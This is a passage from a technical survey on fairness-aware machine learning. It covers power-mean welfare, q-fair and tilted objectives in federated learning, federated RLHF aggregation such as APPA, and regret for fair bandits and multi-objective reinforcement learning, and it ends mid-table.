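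However, the age and education brackets are not the stakeholders in the power mean. A language-model system proposed different reward functions to match priorities such as reaching older or poorer women, and the 200 policies came from those functions. A lower p protects whoever is worst off according to the rewards in the objective, so it does not necessarily help the age or education group doing worst.

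For language models, this kind of breakdown is often impossible. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) notes that several prominent preference datasets don't record who made each comparison, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, on which Xiong and Singh fine-tuned their starting model. With such data, a developer can study how p affects the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, but not which people benefit.

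Where the data do identify people, Gowaikar and colleagues measure how unequally preference models serve them. Using three datasets, of generated images, street views and jokes, they found that the models predicted some users' preferences better than others'. One of their measures applies Atkinson's index to each user's error rate. This reverses the index's usual meaning, because raising ε gives more weight to the lowest numbers, and the lowest error rates belong to the users the model serves best. To focus on badly served users, the measure would have to apply the index to accuracy or use a power mean of errors with an exponent above 1.

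### What a portfolio leaves undecided

The portfolio's guarantee applies to the power mean, not to any one person's reward. At p = 1, policy X gives rewards of (9, 9, 1), with an average of 6.33. A policy that gave (9, 8.1, 0) would leave C with nothing and still count as good enough at α = 0.9, because it would attain 90% of that average.

The fraction α also determines which policies decision-makers see. In the same example, Y alone attains at least 75% of the optimum at every p. A developer who considers 75% sufficient could present only Y, and decision-makers would not learn that Z gives C a reward of 4 instead of 3. Raising α makes it harder to leave out such policies, but it gives decision-makers more of them to compare.

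Kim and colleagues take the stakeholders, their reward functions and their equal weights as given. Changing any of these can change every policy in the portfolio. Someone also has to choose a policy from the finished portfolio, and the guarantee doesn't help with that choice because each policy is nearly optimal for a different range of p.

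## Fairness across clients in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), a server sends the current model to a sample of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages these models, and the cycle repeats. The clients are the stakeholders, and client k's loss F_k measures how badly the model fits that client's data. FedAvg minimizes the weighted average loss p_1 F_1 + … + p_m F_m, where p_k is usually client k's share of all the data.

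A model can have a low average loss and still perform badly for some clients. In one test, a model trained to minimize average loss sorted vehicles into two classes using data from 23 sensors. It was right 87% of the time overall but only 43% of the time on the worst-served tenth of sensors, which is worse than guessing.

The data shares can also misrepresent who will use the model. In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) point out that whether a phone takes part in training may depend on whether it is charging and online. They imagine a model that is trained mainly on expensive phones, which are popular with software engineers, and then used by a much larger population with different habits.

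### Raising each client's loss to a power

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted alpha-fairness from communication networks to this problem. Their q-fair objective is to minimize

p_1 F_1^(q+1)/(q+1) + … + p_m F_m^(q+1)/(q+1).

Multiplying this sum by q + 1 and taking the (q + 1)-th root doesn't change which model is best. The result is the power mean of the losses with exponent q + 1, so the objective is a form of malfare. At q = 0, this power mean is the average loss.

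When we differentiate the objective, the factor q + 1 cancels and client k contributes p_k F_k^q ∇F_k, where ∇F_k is the gradient of the client's loss, which training follows downhill. The q-fair objective multiplies each client's usual influence by its loss to the power q. Suppose three equally weighted clients have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The third client has 1/3 of the total weight at q = 0, 0.8/1.2 = 2/3 at q = 1, and 0.64/0.72 = 8/9 at q = 2. If training then halves the third client's loss to 0.4, its share at q = 2 drops to 2/3.

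A simpler remedy is to give every device the same fixed weight, however much data it has. Li and colleagues found that, compared with their q-fair objective, equal weights tended to make accuracy more even across devices on the training data but less even on new data. They suggest that fixed weights make the model overfit devices with very little data. Under the q-fair objective, a device loses influence once its loss is small.

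### Adjusting the step size

Gradient-based training needs a step size small enough to avoid overshooting but large enough to finish in reasonable time. The right size depends on how fast the gradient changes as the model's parameters change, which depends on q. A developer comparing several values of q would normally have to search for a new step size for each one.

Li and colleagues avoid this search with a bound. If the gradient of F changes at a rate of at most L, then at the current model the gradient of F^(q+1)/(q+1) changes at a rate of at most

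L F^q + q F^(q−1) ‖∇F‖².

This follows from the product rule. The gradient in question is F^q ∇F, and the two terms bound the changes in ∇F and in F^q. The developer finds a good step size once, at q = 0, takes L to be its inverse, and reuses L for every other q. One round of the basic algorithm, q-FedSGD, then has three steps:

1. The server picks a sample of clients, choosing client k with probability p_k, and sends them the model.
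2. Each client computes its loss and gradient, and returns F_k^q ∇F_k together with its value of the bound.
3. The server divides the sum of the returned gradients by the sum of the bounds, and subtracts the result from the model's parameters.

Suppose L = 10, and the three clients in the example all have gradients of length 1. At q = 0 the bounds are 10 each, so the server multiplies every client's gradient by 1/30, or 0.033. At q = 1 the bounds are 3, 3 and 9, which sum to 15. The multipliers become 0.2/15 = 0.013 for the first two clients and 0.8/15 = 0.053 for the third. Compared with q = 0, the third client's multiplier is 60% larger and the other two are 60% smaller.

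Communication is slow in federated learning, so clients usually make many small updates before they report back. They can't make these updates directly on F^(q+1), because it isn't an average over data points. In q-FedAvg, each client instead trains on its ordinary loss, and the resulting change in the model, multiplied by L, replaces the gradient in both formulas. This substitution is a heuristic, and the bound that justifies q-FedSGD doesn't cover it. q-FedAvg needed fewer communication rounds than q-FedSGD on most of the datasets Li and colleagues tried. It needed more on a synthetic dataset with very different clients, perhaps because the local models moved too far from the shared one.

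### Tilted losses

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, use exponentials instead of powers. With equal weights, their tilted loss (TERM) is

(1/t) · log((exp(t F_1) + … + exp(t F_m))/m).

The objective tends to the average loss as t goes to 0, to the largest loss as t goes to infinity, and to the smallest as t goes to minus infinity. Client k's share of the total weight is exp(t F_k) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all clients. The table gives the third client's share for the same losses as before, for those losses doubled, and for those losses with 1 added to each.

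| Objective | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | Doubled | Plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 67% | 67% | 43% |
| q = 2 | 89% | 89% | 53% |
| t = −2 | 13% | 4% | 13% |
| t = 2 | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| t = 5 | 91% | over 99% | 91% |

The q-fair weights depend on ratios between losses, while the tilted weights depend on differences between them. A value of t that works well for one loss function may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another with a different scale.

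A positive t gives more weight to the clients with the highest losses, and a negative t gives them less, which makes sense if those losses come from corrupted data. In one simulation, 80 of 100 annotators labelled images at random, and TERM with t = −2 matched the accuracy of training without those annotators. But the server can't distinguish corrupt data from merely unusual data by a client's high loss alone.

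Developers can also combine a negative t for the examples within a group with a positive t across groups. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (TERM) tests this using classes rather than clients as the groups, on a dataset with one rare class and 30% of its labels shuffled. Accuracy on the rare class rose from 24% to 78%, and overall accuracy rose from 83% to 90%. *FedTilt* (2025) builds on TERM and aims for both fairness and robustness to outliers in federated learning.

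### The worst-case limit

As q or t goes to infinity, the objective approaches that of agnostic federated learning, which minimizes the largest client loss. Mohri and colleagues motivate this objective by uncertainty about the mix of clients the model will serve. The same reasoning supports the worst-off objective as insurance.

They also prove that minimizing the average can leave the worst-served client worse off than necessary, even with unlimited data. In their example, two clients with equal amounts of data must share one prediction, the probability that the label is 1, which is scored by log-loss. The first client's label is always 1, and the second client's is 1 half the time. The table adds q = 1 to the two objectives they compare.

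| Objective | Stated probability | First client's loss | Second client's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (q = 0) | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| q = 1 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Worst case | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Compared with the average objective, the worst-case objective lowers the second client's loss by 0.14 and raises the first client's by 0.41. Setting q = 1 achieves more than half of that reduction while raising the first client's loss by only about a quarter as much.

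The worst-case objective is hard to apply to millions of phones because a few devices with unusual data could dominate training. When there are very many clients, Mohri and colleagues recommend grouping them into clusters and treating each cluster as one stakeholder.

### Whether the average suffers

On the training data, protecting the worst-served clients cannot bring the average loss below that of the model that minimizes it. For a class of simple models, *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* proves that as t rises from zero, the largest loss never increases and the average loss never decreases. But developers usually care about accuracy on new data, where the average can rise or fall.

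In the original 2019 experiments, Li and colleagues trained linear models and small recurrent networks on four datasets. Each cell below gives test accuracy in percent, first at q = 0 and then at the q they selected.

| Dataset | Selected q | Average | Worst tenth of devices | Best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8 / 79.0 | 18.8 / 31.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 / 87.7 | 43.0 / 69.9 | 95.7 / 94.0 |
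| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1 / 66.5 | 15.9 / 23.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1 / 52.1 | 39.7 / 42.1 | 72.9 / 69.0 |

The worst-served devices gained on every dataset, and the average fell on only one, by less than two points. The vehicle result is the most impressive, and *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) reports almost the same gain for TERM on the same sensors, with no change in the average. The 2.4-point gain on Shakespeare probably did not come from the objective. At q = 0.001, a client with ten times another's loss gets only 0.2% more weight, and the gain is no larger than the variation between runs.

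Li and colleagues also compared their method with agnostic federated learning on images of shirts, pullovers and T-shirts. Accuracy on shirts, the hardest group, was 66.0% with the average objective, 71.4% with the agnostic one and 74.7% with the larger of two positive values of q. Overall accuracy was 78.8%, 77.8% and 77.1%, respectively. In theory, no finite q should beat the worst-case objective for the worst group on the training data. The larger q may have done better here by chance, since the agnostic runs varied by about four points, or because an objective that keeps switching between groups is hard to optimize.

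A later test by other researchers was much less favourable. Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023), in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit users' posts. Raising q from 0 to 5 lowered average accuracy from 18.6% to 14.8%. Accuracy fell from 14.8% to 11.7% for the worst-served tenth of users and from 24.6% to 20.2% for the best-served tenth. TERM also performed poorly at every t they tried.

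Li and colleagues call a model fairer if its accuracy varies less across devices, as it did at q = 5. But a power mean of losses doesn't favour this kind of levelling down, because it rises whenever everyone's loss rises. The likelier explanation is that training at q = 5 failed to find a good model.

Iacob and colleagues also ask whether each client does better with the shared model than with one trained on its own data alone. A client that does worse has little reason to take part. On a dataset of handwritten characters, fair federated learning doubled the number of clients that did worse with the shared model. In bargaining terms, a client's own model is its disagreement point, and neither the q-fair objective nor TERM takes it into account. Reweighting also can't do much for two clients that both have high losses but need different models. Letting each client fine-tune the shared model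 on its own data avoids that conflict, if the clients don't all have to use the same model.

### Federated RLHF

Groups that don't want to share their preference data can take part in RLHF in a similar way. *PluralLLM* (2025) uses FedAvg to train a small model that predicts a group's answers to survey questions from a few examples. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) turns these predictions into rewards. In each round, the server's language model answers a batch of questions. Every group scores the answers against its own predicted preferences and returns only the scores. The server combines the groups' scores into one reward per answer and updates the model with PPO.

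Their first study trained Gemma-2B on survey questions from many countries. It compared the average score, the lowest score, the highest score and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low scores in earlier rounds. The differences were often small. The adaptive rule reverts to plain averaging when a fairness index, which is 1 if all groups give the same scores, reaches 0.9. On one task, the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 for two of the scoring methods before reward training, which probably explains why the adaptive and average rules gave matching results there.

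When the model ranked the answers and was graded by Borda score, which here gives credit for each answer in the right position, the adaptive rule had a higher average than plain averaging, 0.61 against 0.58. Its score for the worst-served country was lower, 0.45 against 0.47. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but its table lists that number as the average.

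The same researchers developed the rule further in *APPA*, which raises the threshold for plain averaging to 0.99. Until the index reaches it, each round has three steps:

1. Give each group g a coefficient α_g proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), scaled so that the coefficients sum to 1. Here h_g is the group's running score from earlier rounds, which starts at 0.
2. Reward each answer with the logarithm of the mean of exp(α_g r_g), where r_g is group g's score for that answer, and update the model.
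3. Set each running score h_g to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the group's average score in this round, ready for the next round.

If we treat 1 − h_g as a group's loss, the coefficients in step 1 equal TERM's weights at t = 10. A group whose running score is 0.1 below another's gets a coefficient 2.7 times as large. The formula in step 2 makes little difference when there are many groups, because the exponents are then small and the reward is close to a weighted sum of the scores. So *APPA* comes close to applying a fixed exponential rule to each group's average score over recent rounds.

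The tests used three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and two surveys, one comparing countries and the other comparing demographic groups in the United States. The models had to predict the share of people choosing each answer, or rank the answers by popularity. The prompts didn't name a group, so one response had to serve all the groups, which put them in conflict. In the test by Ramesh and colleagues, by contrast, every prompt named the country. The table gives the ranking results on held-out questions, with the average group score first and the worst group's score second.

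| Survey and model | Average rule | Lowest-score rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
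| US groups, Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Compared with the average rule, *APPA* raised the worst group's score in all six cases and the average score in five. The average fell only for Gemma on the US survey, from 0.518 to 0.503. The lowest-score rule did slightly better than *APPA* for the worst US group with two of the three models.

The differences were mostly smaller when the models predicted shares. With Gemma on the country survey, the worst country scored 0.843 under *APPA* and 0.812 under the average rule, and the averages were 0.861 and 0.839, respectively. With Qwen on the US survey, the lowest-score rule had a higher average than *APPA* (0.823 against 0.780).

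The paper's main claim, an improvement of up to 28% for the worst group, comes from the first row of the table. The original Gemma model scored 0.434 for its worst-served country. Fine-tuning on each question's most common answer cut this to 0.329, and reward training started from the fine-tuned model. The average rule recovered little of the loss, while *APPA* ended 6% above the original model. On the US survey, reward training did not raise the worst group's score for Gemma or Qwen under any rule.

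In these results, as in the GTAlign experiment, the method usually achieved a higher average than training on the average itself. This suggests that its training worked better, for reasons that may have little to do with fairness, so the results don't show that helping the worst-served group involves no trade-off. The paper gives no error bars, and the predictor that supplied the rewards also supplied the preferences used to grade the models.

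The fairness index also needs independent confirmation. When the models predicted shares on the country survey, the main version of the index was exactly 0.0300 lower under the average rule than under the lowest-score rule for all three models. Separate training runs would rarely produce the same gap each time.

The baselines also cover only the two ends of the range, the average and the lowest score. Because *APPA*'s coefficients match those of TERM at t = 10, the most informative comparison would be with a fixed rule that has the same inequality aversion. Without that comparison, the experiments can't separate the benefit of adapting the weights from that of choosing moderate inequality aversion.

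## Bandits and sequential decisions: when to aggregate

*APPA* combines the groups' scores for each answer, whereas the power means in the earlier examples combine stakeholders' expected rewards. The two orders agree at p = 1 but can differ greatly below it. Suppose a policy flips a fair coin between an outcome that gives two stakeholders (10, 0) and one that gives them (0, 10). Each has an expected reward of 5, so taking expectations first gives a power mean of 5 at every p. Taking the power mean of each outcome first gives 0 for both when p is 0 or less, so the expectation is 0. At p = 0.5, the expectation is 2.5.

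Researchers call the expectation-first version the scalarized expected return and the outcome-first version the expected scalarized return. For p ≤ 1, the outcome-first result is never higher than the expectation-first result, because the power mean of an average of reward vectors is at least the average of their power means. Kim and colleagues' portfolio guarantee covers both versions. They recommend outcome-first when a single run matters most, and expectation-first when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate.

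Both versions have an awkward consequence. Under expectation-first welfare, the coin flip scores as high as a guaranteed (5, 5), even though one stakeholder is certain to get nothing. Under outcome-first welfare with p ≤ 0, the coin flip scores no higher than always giving (10, 0), even though it gives both stakeholders a chance of a reward.

### One response or many prompts

Because a language model answers many prompts, an intermediate option is to compute each stakeholder's expected reward over the model's possible responses to each prompt, apply the power mean, and then average over prompts. Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common, and on each the model can give stakeholders A and B rewards of (9, 1), (1, 9) or (4, 4). The table shows the Nash objective (p = 0) for three policies.

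| Policy | Expectation over all prompts first | Expectation within each prompt first | Each response separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Favour A on one kind of prompt, B on the other | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Flip a coin on every prompt | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If A and B both use the model thousands of times and care about their totals, taking expectations over all prompts makes sense, because later answers can make up for a bad one. If a prompt is a single important decision for both of them, good answers to other prompts do little to make up for a bad answer to that one, so judging each response separately is easier to defend.

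Judging each response separately is also easier to implement, because the power mean of a response's scores can serve as the reward in ordinary RLHF, as in GTAlign. But a developer who chooses the per-response version for convenience also changes the objective. In the table, only this version ranks the compromise first.

### When each round serves a different user

The order of operations also matters when a system learns by trying things out on people. In a bandit problem, an algorithm picks one of k options, called arms, in each of T rounds and observes a reward for that arm only. Each arm has an unknown mean reward, and the best arm's mean is μ*. Average regret is μ* minus the average expected reward over all rounds.

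In a clinical trial, each round is a different patient. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that average welfare can be high even if the trial treats its first patients inconsiderately. They therefore treat each patient as a stakeholder and define Nash regret as

NR_T = μ* − (E[μ_(I_1)] × … × E[μ_(I_T)])^(1/T),

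where I_t is the arm that the algorithm picks in round t. Krishna, John and colleagues (2024), in *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits*, generalize this to p-mean regret:

R_T(p) = μ* − ((E[μ_(I_1)]^p + … + E[μ_(I_T)]^p)/T)^(1/p).

For a given algorithm, this regret can only rise or stay the same as p falls.

Each arm in this model has the same mean reward for every user, so they would all want the same arm if they knew which was best. The choice of p determines only how much weight the objective gives to the lower rewards some users receive while the algorithm is finding the best arm.

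For example, suppose one drug works for 80% of patients and another for 20%, and 100 patients need treatment. One trial gives the worse drug to the first ten patients. A second trial flips a coin to choose the drug for each of the first 20. Both give everyone else the better drug, so both use the worse drug ten times on average.

| p | Regret if the first ten get the worse drug | Regret with a coin flip for the first 20 |
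|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| −∞ | 0.60 | 0.30 |

For p below 1, the coin flip has lower regret because no patient is sure to get the worse drug. This advantage comes from taking each patient's expected reward before aggregating across patients. Barman and colleagues also consider the geometric mean of the rewards patients actually receive, but reject it because a single reward of 0 makes the whole mean 0. This can happen even if every patient gets the best drug, since that drug may still fail for one of them.

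*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a less extreme alternative, which aggregates the mean rewards of the arms the algorithm actually picks and takes the expectation last. In any single run, the geometric mean of these mean rewards equals μ* · exp(−L), where L is the average of ln(μ*/μ_(I_t)) over the rounds. In the drug example, each patient who gets the worse drug adds ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the sum used to compute L, whether or not the drug was chosen by a coin flip, so random assignment has almost no advantage.

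### From a special algorithm back to a standard one

The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm is a standard way to keep average regret low. It adds a bonus to each arm's average observed reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm, so it is larger for arms that have been tried less often, which leads the algorithm to try them again.

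Barman and colleagues show that UCB's Nash regret can be close to the maximum of 1. In their example, one arm always gives 1 and the other almost always gives 0. With 1,000 users, UCB tries the bad arm about a dozen times, which lowers the average reward by only about 1%. But the rewards are so predictable that UCB almost certainly tries the bad arm in the same rounds in every run. The users in those rounds have expected rewards so close to zero that the geometric mean over all 1,000 users is at most 0.001. This is a worst case and not typical, since the example needs an arm with a mean of (2e)^(−1000).

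Their remedy, the Nash Confidence Bound algorithm, has two phases:

1. For the first 16 · √(kT log T / log k) rounds, pick arms at random. Each user's expected reward is then at least μ*/k.
2. After that, pick the arm with the highest m + 4 · √(m log T / n), where m is the arm's average observed reward. An arm that has given almost nothing gets almost no bonus, so the algorithm stops trying it.

Its Nash regret is of order √(k log k · log T / T), and a refined version removes the log k. This is close to the best possible, because Nash regret is never lower than average regret, and no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below order √(k/T). A version that doesn't need to know T in advance has a bound larger by a factor of log T.

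These guarantees apply to very long runs. With two arms and 1,000 users, the formula gives about 2,260 rounds of random exploration, which is longer than the whole trial. With a million users, it gives about 101,000 rounds, or 10% of the trial.

Krishna and colleagues returned to ordinary UCB and extended the guarantees to negative p. Their Explore-then-UCB algorithm also starts by picking arms at random, for a shorter time when p is more negative, and then runs UCB with a bonus of 4 · √(log T / n). The proof requires every arm's mean reward to exceed a minimum, which excludes the nearly worthless arm in the earlier example. With two arms and a million users, the minimum is above 1, the highest reward their model allows, so no problem of that size satisfies the assumption. Krishna and colleagues call the assumption mild because the minimum shrinks towards zero as T grows.

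Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, proved that UCB doesn't need this assumption if the exploration phase ends at the right time. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, goes through all the arms in random order, then again in a new random order, until the data show that at least one arm is clearly good. For p ≥ −1, it stops when some arm's number of trials n exceeds

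192 σ² log T / (m − 2 · √(2σ² log T / n))²,

provided that the expression in the large bracket is positive. Here σ measures how noisy the rewards are, and the bracket is a cautious estimate of the arm's mean. For p < −1, the threshold is p² times as high. The algorithm then switches to UCB.

The rule prevents UCB from going back to arms with very low means. By the end of the first phase, the algorithm has tried every arm about equally often, and the UCB bonus has shrunk to roughly a fifth of μ* or less. With high probability, no arm whose mean is below half of μ* can then have the highest total of estimated mean and bonus.

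Welfarist-UCB also allows negative individual rewards, as when a generally useful drug harms one patient, provided that every arm's mean reward is at least zero. Its proof otherwise assumes only that extreme rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution with spread σ. Nash Confidence Bound and Explore-then-UCB require rewards between 0 and 1.

The table compares the regret bounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and σ. For negative p, s stands for −p.

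| Algorithm | 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ p < 0 | p < −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Confidence Bound | √(k/T) | – | – |
| Explore-then-UCB | √(k/T) | k^(3/4) / T^(1/4) | k^(1/2) / T^(1/(4s)) |
| Welfarist-UCB | √(k/T) | k^((s+1)/2) / √T | s · k^((s+1)/2) / √T |

At p = −2, halving the Explore-then-UCB bound takes 256 times as many users, compared with four times as many for the Welfarist-UCB bound. With the logarithms restored, the Welfarist-UCB bound is σ · √(k log T · log k / T) for p ≥ 0. For negative p, it is the expression in the table times σ · √(log T).

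### Why a lower p makes regret harder to control

The first user arrives before there are any data, so no algorithm can guarantee that user more than the expected reward of a randomly chosen arm, however many users come later. At p = −∞, regret depends only on the user with the lowest expected reward, so no algorithm can guarantee that it shrinks towards zero as T grows.

At a finite negative p, later users' rewards can make up for the first users' low ones if there are enough later users. Suppose only one of ten arms gives any reward, the first thousandth of users get a random arm, and everyone else gets the best one. The early users each have an expected reward of μ*/10. The p-mean regret is 0.09% of μ* at p = 1, 0.23% at p = 0, 0.9% at p = −1, 21% at p = −3 and 60% at p = −5. The power mean raises each reward to the power p = −s, so an early user's term in the sum is 10^s times as large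 as a later user's. With k arms it can be k^s times as large, which is why the bounds grow so quickly with s.

The Welfarist-UCB bound is informative only if it is below μ*. If we ignore constants and logarithms, and take σ and μ* to be about 1, this requires more than s² · k^(s+1) users. With ten arms, that is 100 users at p = −1, 90,000 at p = −3 and 25 million at p = −5. Sarkar and colleagues call this "no free fairness". They have not proved that every algorithm needs this many users, because the lower bound they cite is for average regret.

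In 2026, Sarkar and colleagues extended the two-phase design to linear bandits, where each arm is a list of d features and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all arms, so trying one arm also gives information about others, and there can be infinitely many arms. During exploration, their FairLinBandit algorithm flips a coin each round to decide whether to pick an arm that helps estimate the weights or draw one from a distribution whose expected reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best arm's. After exploration, it switches to a standard linear bandit algorithm.

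The resulting Nash regret is of order d/√T, ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as d^(5/4), which is twice as large at d = 16. No algorithm can improve on growth proportional to d. For negative p, the new bound is multiplied by d^(s/2), and below p = −1 it is also multiplied by s. On problems that Sarkar and colleagues built from two web-search ranking datasets, FairLinBandit consistently had lower regret than the earlier algorithm.

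### When past rewards change the best action

In these bandits, each user receives one reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the same stakeholders collect rewards over many steps, and each action can change which rewards are available later. For a single stakeholder, the standard approach uses the Bellman recursion:

V(state) = max over actions of (immediate reward + expected V(next state)).

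This works because rewards add up. The reward the stakeholder has already received adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on nonlinear objectives in deep reinforcement learning, notes that such objectives lack this additivity.

In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Siddique, Li and colleagues give an example with two stakeholders who have already received (10, 2). One action would bring their totals to (11, 2), the other to (10, 3). Both totals have the same average, but the Nash product is 22 for the first action and 30 for the second. Had the stakeholders received (2, 10) instead, the same actions would lead to (3, 10) and (2, 11), and the first would be better, with a Nash product of 30 against 22. The best action can therefore differ between two visits to the same state, so no recursion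 over states alone can find it.

Adding each stakeholder's total reward so far to the state fixes this. The algorithm then receives no reward until the end, when it gets the power mean of the totals, and the usual recursion works again. But the number of states grows very quickly with the number of stakeholders. If each total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, each original state becomes about a million states with three stakeholders and about 10^20 with ten.

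### Welfare Q-learning

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Fan and colleagues avoid this growth by using past rewards only when the algorithm chooses an action. They adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates of the total future reward from each action in each state. Their version, Welfare Q-learning, stores a vector in each cell, with one number per stakeholder. To choose an action, it adds the rewards so far to each action's vector and picks the action whose sum has the highest welfare.

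Suppose the table predicts future rewards of (4, 1) for one action and (1, 4) for another. If no rewards have been received so far, both actions have a Nash product of 4. If the rewards so far are (10, 2), the predicted totals are (14, 3) and (11, 6), with products of 42 and 66, so the algorithm picks the second action. If they are (2, 10), it picks the first.

The best way to continue after an action also depends on past rewards, but the table stores only one predicted future per action, so the method is a compromise. Fan and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, but not that it finds the best policy. They prove that maximizing expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, even approximately and even when a table can list every state. In their experiments, the algorithm did better than optimizing weighted sums of the rewards and better than choosing actions without regard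 to past rewards.

### Welfare of expected values

This intractability result applies to outcome-first welfare. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) takes expectations first, which makes planning much easier. It describes a policy by its occupancies d(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. Stakeholder i's value is then the sum of d(s, a) · R_i(s, a) over all states and actions, where R_i is that stakeholder's reward function.

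Each stakeholder's value is linear in the occupancies, as are the constraints that keep the occupancies consistent with the environment. The power mean is concave for p ≤ 1, so standard convex optimization can find the occupancies that maximize it. The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its occupancy in the current state. It doesn't need a record of past rewards, but it may have to be random, and it depends on where the process starts.

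Cousins and colleagues use small examples to show how familiar methods fail with the worst-off objective. In the simplest, every step offers the same two actions, one giving two stakeholders rewards of (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The best policy picks each action half the time, but policy iteration may never find it. This standard method repeatedly improves a policy, assuming each time that the current policy will be followed in later steps. Suppose each step counts 90% as much as the one before, and the current policy always serves the first stakeholder. Under that assumption, later steps give the first stakeholder 9 and the second 0, so the method switches entirely to serving the second. The next iteration switches back, and the policy keeps alternating forever.

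Exploration can fail too. If a third action gives both stakeholders 2/3, the best policy always takes it. But an algorithm that lets the stakeholders take turns exploring in their own interest will probably not try this action often enough to learn that it is best, since it is neither stakeholder's favorite.

In another example, the first stakeholder receives a reward of 3 before the repeated choice begins. With the same 90% discount, the choices that follow are worth 9 in total. The best policy serves the first stakeholder a third of the time and the second two thirds, so both end up with 6. Someone has to decide how far back past advantages count. If the developer restarts the calculation after the first step, the policy returns to half and half, and the first stakeholder keeps the full head start of 3. If the calculation never restarts, the second stakeholder has priority forever, even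 long after the head start has stopped mattering.

A fair policy may have to act at random, so a learner's individual actions can't be judged as mistakes. Cousins and colleagues instead require the learner, at each step, either to explore or to output a complete policy whose welfare is within ε of the best. Their algorithm, E4, explores until it has tried every action often enough in the states it can readily reach. With high probability, it meets the requirement and keeps the total number of exploration steps within a limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit is proportional to the number of actions, the square of the number of states and (λ/ε)³, where λ is the most that welfare can change per unit change in the stakeholders' values.

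For the average and worst-off objectives, λ is 1, and the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of stakeholders. At p = −1 with equal weights, λ equals the number of stakeholders, so the limit grows roughly with the cube of that number. For p from 0 up to but not including 1, λ is infinite, because a stakeholder's marginal weight can grow without bound as their value approaches zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the Nash objective unless every stakeholder's value stays above some positive minimum.

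*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2022) studies regret under Nash welfare for a learner that goes through T episodes of H steps each, with n stakeholders, S states and A actions. Its algorithm's regret is at most of order n · H^(n+1) · S · √(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order n · (H/2)^n · √(SAT). With 20 steps per episode, each additional stakeholder multiplies this lower bound by more than ten. But much of this growth may come from the units in which regret is measured. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and regret measures the product of the stakeholders' values instead of its n-th root, the product can be as large as H^n.

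## How much data each objective needs

When a system learns by trying things out on people, a very negative p can require many more users, because the system has no data when the first users arrive. In RLHF, developers usually collect the comparisons before they train the policy, so whether a lower p requires more comparisons depends largely on how much an error in one stakeholder's estimated value can change the power mean. The worst-off objective is about as robust to such errors as the average, but it needs more data from small groups. The Nash objective can be much more sensitive to them than either.

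### How an error in one value moves the power mean

If stakeholder i's value v_i is off by a small amount, the power mean M is off by about that amount times the stakeholder's marginal weight, w_i (v_i/M)^(p−1). At p = 1 this weight is w_i, so the average moves by less than the error. At p = −∞, the power mean is the lowest value, which is off by at most the largest error in any stakeholder's value.

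At a finite negative p, the marginal weight can't exceed w_i^(1/p). This follows from substituting the power mean's upper limit, w_i^(1/p) · v_i, for M. With ten equally weighted stakeholders, the limit on the marginal weight is 1.6 at p = −5, 10 at p = −1 and ten billion at p = −0.1. For p from 0 up to but not including 1, the marginal weight grows without limit as a stakeholder's value approaches zero.

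Suppose two equally weighted stakeholders have values of 1 and 0.0001, and a developer misreads the second value as 0.0004. The table shows how much this error of 0.0003 changes the power mean.

| p | True power mean | Estimated power mean | Change | Change divided by the error |
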